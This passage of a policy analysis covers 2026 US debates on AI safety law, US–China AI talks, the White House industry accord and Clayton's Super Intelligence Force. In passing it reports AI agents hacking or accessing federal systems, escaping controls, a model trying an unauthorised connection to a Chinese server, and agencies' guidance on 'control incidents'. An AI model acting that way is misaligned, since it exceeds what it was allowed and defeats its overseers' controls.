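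Josh Hawley was much closer to the Democrats, since he had written his testing bill with one. He avoided a direct fight with the president by welcoming the administration's informal testing. Unlike Sanders, he would let companies keep building advanced AI while the government tests it. He would put the Energy Department in charge and keep the results classified, whereas Lori Trahan said on 15 September that responsibility belonged in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it".

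She was speaking at the Pro-Human AI Assembly, an event in Washington that also featured Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. Bannon had gone further than Tillis or Hawley by signing a public statement in October 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. Most Democrats in Congress have not asked for that much, though Sanders's permanent ban would go further still. Sanders and Bannon agree about very little else. Bannon holds no office, but he has a large audience among Trump's supporters.

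Other conservative audiences were hearing the same warnings. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that has warned about extinction for years, appeared on Tucker Carlson's show. Sun said that some people in the AI safety movement had hesitated to talk to Carlson or Sanders, and that much of the left had dismissed the danger as marketing.

The dissent had little effect on Republican senators that week. Several of them told Roll Call that the group had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch on 15 September. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, said he did not see a solution "to the point that it's going to have a vote".

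## What lawmakers asked of the US–China talks, and what came of them

David Sacks and Mike Johnson argued in September 2026 that the United States couldn't slow AI down because China would race ahead. An agreement with China would weaken that argument. Trump had three chances to seek one that year, when he met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Only the president and his officials can negotiate for the United States, so members of Congress mostly wrote letters. Many Democrats asked Trump for safety agreements. Republicans, and quite a few Democrats, asked him not to give away American technology.

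### Earlier attempts

The first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved very little. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) explains that Biden's officials brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The American experts had no technical counterparts to talk to, and the United States was unwilling to lift the controls.

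The two governments made more progress on a narrower subject. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz. The agreement was a political statement without inspections or penalties. Neither side probably gave up much, since neither had said it wanted to let a machine make that decision.

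A month later Congress put a similar principle into American law, as Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025. Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had written the provision. As they quote it, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" or the principle of keeping a human involved in using nuclear weapons. "Should" makes this sound more like a statement of policy than a ban, but because it is a statute, it outlasted the change of president.

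### The Beijing summit

Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, about five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to MeriTalk, Bernie Sanders wanted the two leaders to share technical information, set safety standards for models and consider "AI redlines", or things no developer may do. He also raised the possibility of restricting superintelligent AI that people could not control, and compared the task to Cold War arms agreements. His request was fairly modest compared with the permanent ban he proposed in September.

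China had its own reasons to talk. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says that Chinese officials first suspected Mythos was American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. They then worried that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools, keep China from using them, and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. That fear gives the Chinese government reason to want rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis, even if it never worries about extinction.

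Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC during the summit that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety. According to Semafor, he said they would discuss "best practices" to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", such as criminals and terrorists. The plan covered much less than Sanders had asked for. Better security might stop a terrorist from stealing a model, but it would do little about a model its own developer couldn't control.

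Bessent also said the protocol was possible only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). His reasoning makes political sense, because a president whose country is ahead can negotiate without looking weak. But the lead may be small. The same report cites a Commerce Department analysis that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the best American models.

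The history of nuclear weapons also gives some reason to doubt Bessent's argument. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, when their forces were much closer to equal. A country that is behind has good reason to reject limits that would keep it there. A lead may help the United States start talks about testing, but it could make China less willing to accept a cap on development.

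Senators disagreed about the talks, but not along party lines. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, told Semafor that he supported them because the two countries needed "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, who wants compulsory testing in the United States, was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and expected the talks to involve theft of intellectual property.

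### The September letters

Before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September, Democratic members of Congress sent the administration three letters asking for agreements on AI.

In a letter on 15 September, Lieu and Markey asked Trump only to seek a commitment from Xi that China would keep people in control of nuclear launches, according to National Herald's *US lawmakers want Trump to seek China’s pledge on human control*. They cited Section 1638 as proof that the United States already followed this rule, and they did not accuse China of planning otherwise. Xi had said much the same to Biden, so a new promise would mainly have confirmed that the understanding survived the change of president.

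On 18 September a larger group wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led the letter with Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs, and 26 colleagues joined them. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists four aims for the talks:

- shared safety standards and red lines
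- a permanent crisis channel, which each side could also use to report unusual events
- measures to address the spread of advanced AI to third parties
- a dialogue between American and Chinese researchers on AI safety

The letter named engineered pathogens and attacks on infrastructure as shared dangers, and said the two countries had "no reliable means to inform one another" of AI risks. It asked for practical steps and did not list a pause among its aims. Greg Casar signed it two weeks after he and Sanders announced their bill to ban superintelligence, so he evidently saw no conflict between asking the administration for modest steps and asking Congress for a ban.

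On 23 September, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, and 16 other senators made the most ambitious request, for a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use frontier models. They wanted the talks to cover testing standards, monitoring of models, human control of autonomous systems, and "technological verification" that both sides were keeping their promises, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The signers included Maria Cantwell, Elizabeth Warren and Tammy Duckworth.

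The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in the development of advanced AI, IANS reported. They said safeguards in both countries were inadequate. The American testing scheme was voluntary, and although China reportedly required testing and registration for some uses of AI, the senators didn't know how consistently it enforced those requirements. They wanted Congress to keep working on domestic rules in the meantime, which avoids making American safety law depend on China's agreement.

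It is unclear why no Republicans signed. Lieu had a Republican partner, Nathaniel Moran, on his kill-switch bill, and Lankford had welcomed talks in May. Some Republicans may not have wanted to tell their own president how to negotiate the week before a summit, or the Democrats may not have asked them. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, had urged Trump to seek an AI treaty with Xi, so the idea had some support on the right.

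### Limits on chips and copying

Republicans who spoke about China and AI were usually more concerned with keeping American technology from China. In May, Thom Tillis complained that China had been "caught red handed" copying American models through distillation. He thought the American lead would shrink unless the government held China accountable.

The argument over chips lasted longer. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the profits going to the US government. Members of both parties objected. Before the Beijing summit, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, led a bipartisan group of 16 senators in a resolution calling for a tough line on China. NOTUS's *Bipartisan Senators Push Tough China Stance Before Trump-Xi Summit* reports that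 Coons warned against giving "away the store" for "fig leaves". According to *Senator Coons leads bipartisan group of senators highlighting Chinese threat* (2026), from Coons's office, China was seeking weaker export controls on the most advanced chips.

Chuck Schumer agreed with the Republicans on this point. In September he pressed Trump to restrict China's access to advanced American AI chips and the equipment for making them. He, Wyden and colleagues had signed a letter opposing Trump's decision to suspend a rule extending export controls to companies owned by blacklisted firms. In the letter, which Nextgov's *Dem senators take umbrage with new China tech trade* (2025) dates to November 12, 2025, they asked that export controls be "no longer used as a bargaining chip".

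Van Hollen, Warren and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico signed both that letter and the September letter on AI safety. They evidently saw no contradiction in keeping chips from China while asking it to accept safety rules, though China might not agree to those terms.

### What the governments agreed in Washington

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng began the talks on AI in New York four days before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). They had met mainly to discuss trade. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

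At the summit Xi said that AI must remain "always under human control". The main results the White House announced afterwards were plans for the two governments to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

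The two governments used different names for the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and said that Xi had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for AI (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Three days after the announcement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called it an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). The name matters a little because American officials use "super intelligence" for all AI. A reader who takes the term in its usual sense could think the two countries had agreed to discuss machines smarter than people, rather than AI in general.

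The two governments disagreed more seriously about international rules. The Chinese spokesperson said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. The Trump administration had told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and he said much the same in Shenzhen. This position allows a private agreement with Xi but rules out a joint proposal for a global AI agency.

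### November

Bessent gave the clearest account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This went beyond his remarks in May and was close to part of what Van Hollen's group wanted, though exchanging best practices would not oblige anyone to test a model.

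Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump told NBC he and Xi both thought it good to have "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks.

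Bessent announced a more specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement as he described it covers far more than nuclear weapons, so it could be an important advance on the 2024 understanding. But VOA found that neither government had put it in a written statement after the talks, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

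The promise is also vague. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Someone given ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is involved but has little control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

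The next round of the dialogue was due the following week, on 27 November according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. On the 24th, Caixin's *中美人工智能對話，下一步該談什麼* (2026), an opinion piece in a Chinese business outlet, still described it as upcoming. It is unclear whether this round took place; the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was a separate event.

| Request | Who asked | Result by early December 2026 |
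|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launches | Lieu and Markey | No new written pledge; an unwritten understanding on "major" military operations, according to Bessent |
| A crisis channel | Meeks, Bera, Jacobs and colleagues | Agreed in September, with few details |
| Shared testing standards | Both groups of Democrats | A plan to exchange testing practices, but no announced standard |
| Limits on the spread of AI to third parties | Meeks, Bera, Jacobs and colleagues | Bessent's stated aim in May, with no announced measure |
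| A formal agreement with technical verification | Van Hollen and colleagues | None announced |
| Consideration of a mutual pause | Van Hollen and colleagues | No pause announced |
| Tighter limits on chips | Schumer and members of both parties | New US restrictions on 16 November; licensed H200 sales still allowed |

The Democrats can't claim much credit for the incident channel, though it closely matches one of their requests. The administration had been planning AI talks since May, and officials may well have decided on the channel before the letters arrived.

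### How useful the incident channel could be

A channel for warnings can be valuable even if the governments don't trust each other. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test that went wrong, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack and respond in kind. American officials could prevent that by quickly explaining that it was an accident and sharing details that would help the company stop the agents.

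But the public doesn't know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An official who doesn't know what counts as a serious incident may wait too long to send a warning, or send so many that the other side stops reading them. A government might also prefer to say nothing about an accident that exposed a secret program.

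The American side has another problem, which Congress could fix without China. Companies don't have to tell federal officials about accidents like the Hugging Face attack, so the channel depends on companies volunteering this information. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting rule would require them to report it.

### Whether talks invite a trade of chips for safety

Critics of the talks fear that China will offer safety promises and ask for chips in return. Singer, who supports the talks, thinks the United States should reject any such deal. The exchange would favor China because it could use the chips immediately and couldn't easily be made to return them, and it could break a promise to test its models without anyone noticing. More chips would also help Chinese companies train the powerful models that the promise was meant to make safer.

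The fear is more reasonable because Bessent and He lead both the AI dialogue and the trade negotiations. They can weigh tariffs, farm purchases, chips and safety together, which makes it easier for one side to suggest exchanging a concession on one for a concession on another. The arrangement also has an advantage, because both men have the authority to make a deal, which the delegates in Geneva probably lacked.

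So far there is little evidence of a US concession on chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules by restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, including in data centers abroad. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s. According to Lee, Chinese officials had delayed earlier purchases because some feared depending on American technology. The H200 may therefore be worth less in negotiations than American senators assume, although China would surely value access to better chips or the machines to make them.

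The chip dispute could also lead China to suspend the AI talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate against the November restrictions. China describes the AI talks as integral to the wider relationship, so they may suffer when that relationship sours. In July 2024, China likewise broke off nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

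Besides chips, the United States could offer to make the same promises it asks of China, or to help Chinese organisations fix flaws in software that both countries use. Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, suggests considering China for some kind of "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of AI. Anyone who knows about a flaw can exploit it as well as fix it, so American officials would have to be careful about when they share flaws and how much they reveal. Singer would apply similar caution to testing, letting the two sides discuss how to organise teams that try to make models misbehave, but not the specialist biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

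### Whether anyone could verify a pause

Van Hollen's group was right to ask for verification and a pause together, because neither country would halt development for long if it suspected the other of continuing. Whether verification is possible depends on what the two countries agree to stop.

The United States and China could check compliance with a ban on very large training runs at least partly from outside. A chip that performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in two of the bills in Congress. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 such chips. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the site would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as a small city. Satellite images and records of power use could reveal a site that large.

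A developer willing to take a year would need only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, and could divide the chips among several sites. The bigger difficulty is that a data center looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the machines, or to chips that record their own activity. Both governments would worry, with some reason, that the inspectors were spies.

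A pause on all advanced development would be much harder to check than a limit on large training runs. Researchers could keep improving their methods with small experiments and start a large run as soon as the pause ended. A pause would still delay the most powerful models, but because it is hard to check, a country that mistrusts the other would probably accept a limit on large runs well before a general halt.

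The senators compared their proposal with the arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which included ways to check compliance. The comparison is fair in that those two governments also distrusted each other and still reached agreements. It is weaker on verification, because satellites could count missile silos, which took years to build, while anyone with a copy of an AI model can duplicate it in hours. Governments also owned the missiles, whereas private companies build most of the leading AI models and expect to make a lot of money from them.

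The comparison works better for the incident channel. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link in 1963, and in 1971 they promised to warn each other immediately about accidents that might involve a nuclear explosion. Neither required inspections, and both came before the treaties that limited weapons. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but that competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". If she is right, warnings and shared testing methods are realistic aims for now, and a mutual pause is not.

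### What Congress can do

After the Beijing summit, the *Senate Foreign Relations Democrats Statement on Trump-Xi Summit* said that Trump had failed to advance any objectives important to the American people. The Democrats had no power to negotiate a better outcome. Trump and Xi have announced no treaty on AI. The Senate must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, but the president can avoid that vote by choosing a less formal agreement.

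Congress can still find out what he agreed to. A law it strengthened in 2022 lets the senior member of either party on the House or Senate foreign affairs committee request the text of a non-binding agreement with another country. Meeks could therefore ask for any document that describes the incident channel. A request would be less useful for the military understanding, which may not have been written down.

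Congress can also set conditions in advance. When it approved the 1972 limits on missiles, it added a demand from Senator Henry Jackson that no later treaty leave the United States with smaller forces than the Soviet Union. Since 2011 it has used spending bills to stop NASA from working directly with China without special approval. Congress could pay for American testers to take part in the AI dialogue, or forbid officials from sharing certain information in it.

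Lawmakers who fear a trade of chips for safety could write export controls into law so that the president has less to offer. Some have tried to do this through the annual defence bill. But a law will have little effect if the president doesn't enforce it and Congress doesn't object. In 2025, Trump repeatedly put off enforcing a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. Republicans complained but took no legal or legislative action, according to Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears*. A spokesperson for Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind one of the chip bills, said the senator trusted Trump's judgement on China.

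## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

### From a state dinner to a signing

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the White House state dinner for Xi Jinping in September. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the accord that Trump signed the following week to their conversation. The two men discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about principles the leading companies could all accept, and sent a draft to other executives before their next meeting with Trump.

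The sources for this account are anonymous, and Meta declined to comment, but five people told Politico much the same thing, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Two of them said that Huang and administration officials had also helped to shape the text.

Trump signed the accord at a White House lunch on 29 September, fifteen days after he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. He didn't have to change his mind to sign it, because the accord does not mention extinction and lets the companies police themselves, as Johnson had already recommended. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," Trump told reporters, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President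 JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Trump also had political reasons to want an agreement. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and AP described the meeting as an effort to address Americans' fears about AI. That same day he backed a rapid expansion of data centers despite local opposition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Shortly before the lunch, Nextgov had reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from two federal agencies and tried to hack the Education Department's website, which was much harder to dismiss than a forecast of extinction.

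### What the companies promised

Six executives signed the accord with Trump: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Zuckerberg and Huang. Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company, though some later reports list Sam Altman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch but did not sign.

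The accord fits on one page, most of which appears in ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Each company agrees to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
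3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the company's board will oversee the work and receive the reports.

The first promise is broader than Trump's June testing scheme because it also covers training. The part about unintended hacking is clearly aimed at accidents like the Hugging Face attack.

The third promise matters most, but it has a large gap. An auditor can check whether controls operate as intended without judging whether they are good enough. A company could pass by running one weak test for biological dangers exactly as planned. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would close this gap for the largest developers.

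The signatories also did not name any auditors or decide what an auditor must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Each company can choose its own auditor. California may fill part of this gap, because in October it enacted laws creating a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

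The fourth promise depends on what "independent" means, which the accord doesn't define. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could replace a director who caused him trouble. A board committee is still better than leaving safety to the engineers, since directors who receive a bad report in writing can't easily claim later that nobody told them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI. Trump's signature does not exempt the companies from antitrust law. Amodei had asked the government for help with this problem, but the accord does not provide it.

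The signatories wrote only that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". That is a weak commitment, but Trump signed it after months of resisting new rules, so his critics in Congress can reasonably cite it against him.

### What happens if a company breaks its word

The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". It sets no penalties or deadlines and names no agency to supervise the companies. Without a deadline, it is hard to say when a company that has not hired an auditor has broken its promise.

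The FTC may be able to enforce the accord indirectly. It can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a company that publicly promises an audit and never has one may be doing that. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes this argument in the accord's favour. Cato, a libertarian think tank, likes that companies can choose auditors without government licensing. It also thinks audits would help courts tell a reckless company from an unlucky one.

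Cato's argument is strongest when a company lies outright. If a company claimed that an auditor had approved its controls when no audit had happened, the FTC would have a simple case. Vague promises are hard to enforce, because a company that hired a friendly auditor who asked easy questions would still have kept its promise as written.

On 30 September an FTC official confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it can't have been a response to the accord. The FTC can legally compel companies to produce documents, which nobody can do under the accord. If the FTC publishes its findings, the inquiry could reveal more about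 how the companies handle safety than the promised audits do. No case appears to have resulted from the inquiry by early December.

### Biden's commitments of July 2023

Three years earlier, Biden had obtained voluntary promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

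| | Biden's commitments, 2023 | The accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Independent experts help test models before release | An auditor checks the company's controls |
| Loss of control | Tests for self-replication and for what models do with tools | Monitoring of alignment, and controls against unintended hacking |
| Information for the government | Companies share information on dangerous capabilities | No promise |
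| Information for the public | Reports on new models' abilities and limits | No promise |
| Board oversight | No promise | An independent committee |
| Future law | The promises last until similar regulations take effect | Law "may make sense" over time |

The accord is better than Biden's 2023 commitments on corporate management, because those commitments gave nobody the job of checking whether a company had kept them. It is worse on disclosure, because an auditor who found something alarming could report it to the board without anyone having to tell the government or the public.

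The two presidents also presented their agreements differently. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* said that the Biden administration was already developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. Biden issued the order within about three months, but Congress never passed the legislation. The 2023 case therefore gives some support to the view that voluntary promises can lead to binding rules, though Trump later revoked the order.

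Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but stayed out in 2026. Staying out seems to have done neither company much harm, which suggests that reputational pressure on companies is fairly weak.

### Clayton's task force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Three other officials would help lead it: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They would report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, according to Trump's post, which AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces.

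Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. He had already rejected a pause in AI development, telling CNBC that no American should think it "a good strategy", according to WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). He has no background in technology, but his experience of financial regulation may be relevant. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that he pointed to how financial regulators had developed risk models with banks. Banks must obey their regulators, so the comparison suggests something stronger than the accord.

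Trump had said he would model the Super Intelligence Force on the Space Force, which Congress created by statute with its own budget and personnel, but no statute created the new group. Its four leaders have other full-time jobs, and any legal power they use comes from those jobs. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

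The Force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days to recommend how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The deadline is 12 February 2027, several weeks into the new Congress.

At the meeting, Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took charge of a working group on the accord. Trump had earlier spoken of a separate committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", but the working group is the closest thing to an overseer that the administration has described in any detail. Michael was to design a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks. Kupor was assigned critical infrastructure, and Ferguson law enforcement.

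The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, and Clayton said David Sacks would lead it. Sacks had backed the idea of a voluntary slowdown by companies but had also called the public reaction to the September warnings a panic, so worried researchers may doubt his conclusions if he finds little danger. Still, one of the report's three subjects, "model control and accountability", is closer to the researchers' fears than anything in the June order. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

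### Incident reports

Clayton's language soon became tougher than Trump's. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". On 17 October Clayton said the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that a company was responsible if its product hacked a website. Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton cited this case as a reason the Force was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

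If Clayton recommends a mandatory system, Trump will need a legal basis for it. He will have to either use the Defense Production Act as Biden did, which was disputed, or ask Congress to pass a law.

Other agencies produced the most detailed guidance of the autumn. On 16 October three of them, including the NSA and the standards agency NIST, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. They defined a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. They advised companies to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in their controls, and to resume work after an assessment only when leaders are satisfied with the risk, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. They also recommended using independent external auditors. The officials treated loss of control,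 at least on a small scale, as an ordinary engineering problem, weeks after the president had mocked people who feared it on a much larger scale.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to coordinate AI cases and serve as the department's contact with Clayton's group. The task force also takes in the work of the one that Trump set up to fight state AI laws, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The department is therefore defending companies against the states, while Clayton expects it to punish them. Part of the task force's job is to advise on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

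When the Force met again on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed how banks, power companies and similar businesses could report attacks without fear of legal trouble. The law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December, and only Congress could extend it. By early December the Force had announced committees, a study and plans, but it does not appear to have published a standard or its recommendations.

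### The Cantwell and Rounds letters

In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton, urging the government to develop a national strategy for AI safety and cyberdefence.

The senators wrote again on 18 November, more urgently. They said that AI was finding weaknesses in software faster than defenders could cope, and gave recent examples. AI had discovered flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and government sites in Europe and elsewhere had gone offline after researchers disclosed the flaws. The senators also mentioned rogue AI that had disrupted banking services, and a Chinese model that had tried, without permission, to connect to a server in China during a test.

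Cantwell and Rounds mainly asked for faster development and use of AI tools for defence, and for strong security standards for autonomous agents. They wrote that the country could not "rely on individual companies to solve a problem that spans the entire digital economy". This is a polite but fairly direct criticism of self-policing from both a Republican and a Democrat. An audit of one company's controls will not find a flaw in software that everyone uses.

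Clayton does not appear to have answered either letter publicly by early December. The Force's work on reporting and critical infrastructure partly overlaps with the letters' requests, but it began before the second letter. The senators were asking officials to use authority they already had, so they didn't first need to win an argument about licensing or state law. That probably made it easier for the senators to agree, but it also left Clayton free to ignore their requests.

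### First step or substitute

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. There are decent reasons to believe him. Six rival companies have publicly accepted that outsiders should check their safety controls, so they will find it harder to argue that it would be excessive for Congress to require audits. A victim's lawyer could also use the accord to show what careful companies thought was necessary. Some companies, such as Meta, had previously promised much less.

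One reason to see the accord as a substitute for binding legislation is that Zuckerberg, who had urged Trump to keep regulation light, developed the idea with a Speaker who wanted companies to regulate themselves. At the time, senators in both parties were pressing for votes on binding bills. AP noted that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. Two weeks earlier, Amodei and Altman had gone further by offering outside evaluators the same access that employees have. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told AP that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks.

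Both readings can be true, because a company can keep its promises and still use them to argue against a law. Given the accord's origins, at least some of the people behind it probably hoped to avoid regulation. If so, they had limited success. AP reported on 4 December that several AI bills and drafts, some bipartisan, had been circulating in Congress in recent weeks.

The companies' later conduct is better evidence of whether they took the accord seriously than their motives are. A company that took it seriously would name its auditor, say what the auditor could see, let the auditor judge whether the controls were adequate, and publish at least a summary of the findings, including the bad ones. The most convincing sign would be delaying a release because the auditor or a board committee had found a problem. A company that wanted only a substitute for legislation would hire an auditor, keep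 the report private, and cite the audit whenever Congress proposed a law. Lobbying against such a law would also suggest insincerity, since a sincere signatory has little reason to oppose a bill that makes its competitors do the same things.

No signatory appears to have published an audit under the accord by early December. Anthropic's five-year contract with Accenture suggests serious spending on evaluation, but Amodei had promised outside evaluators before the accord existed, and the contract itself provides no audit results. According to CNA's November report, OpenAI and other companies had often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them. Several of those escapes happened before the companies signed, so they don't prove that anyone has broken the accord. A prompt report of a new incident, with the auditor's findings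 attached, would be the first good evidence that the accord had changed how a company behaves.

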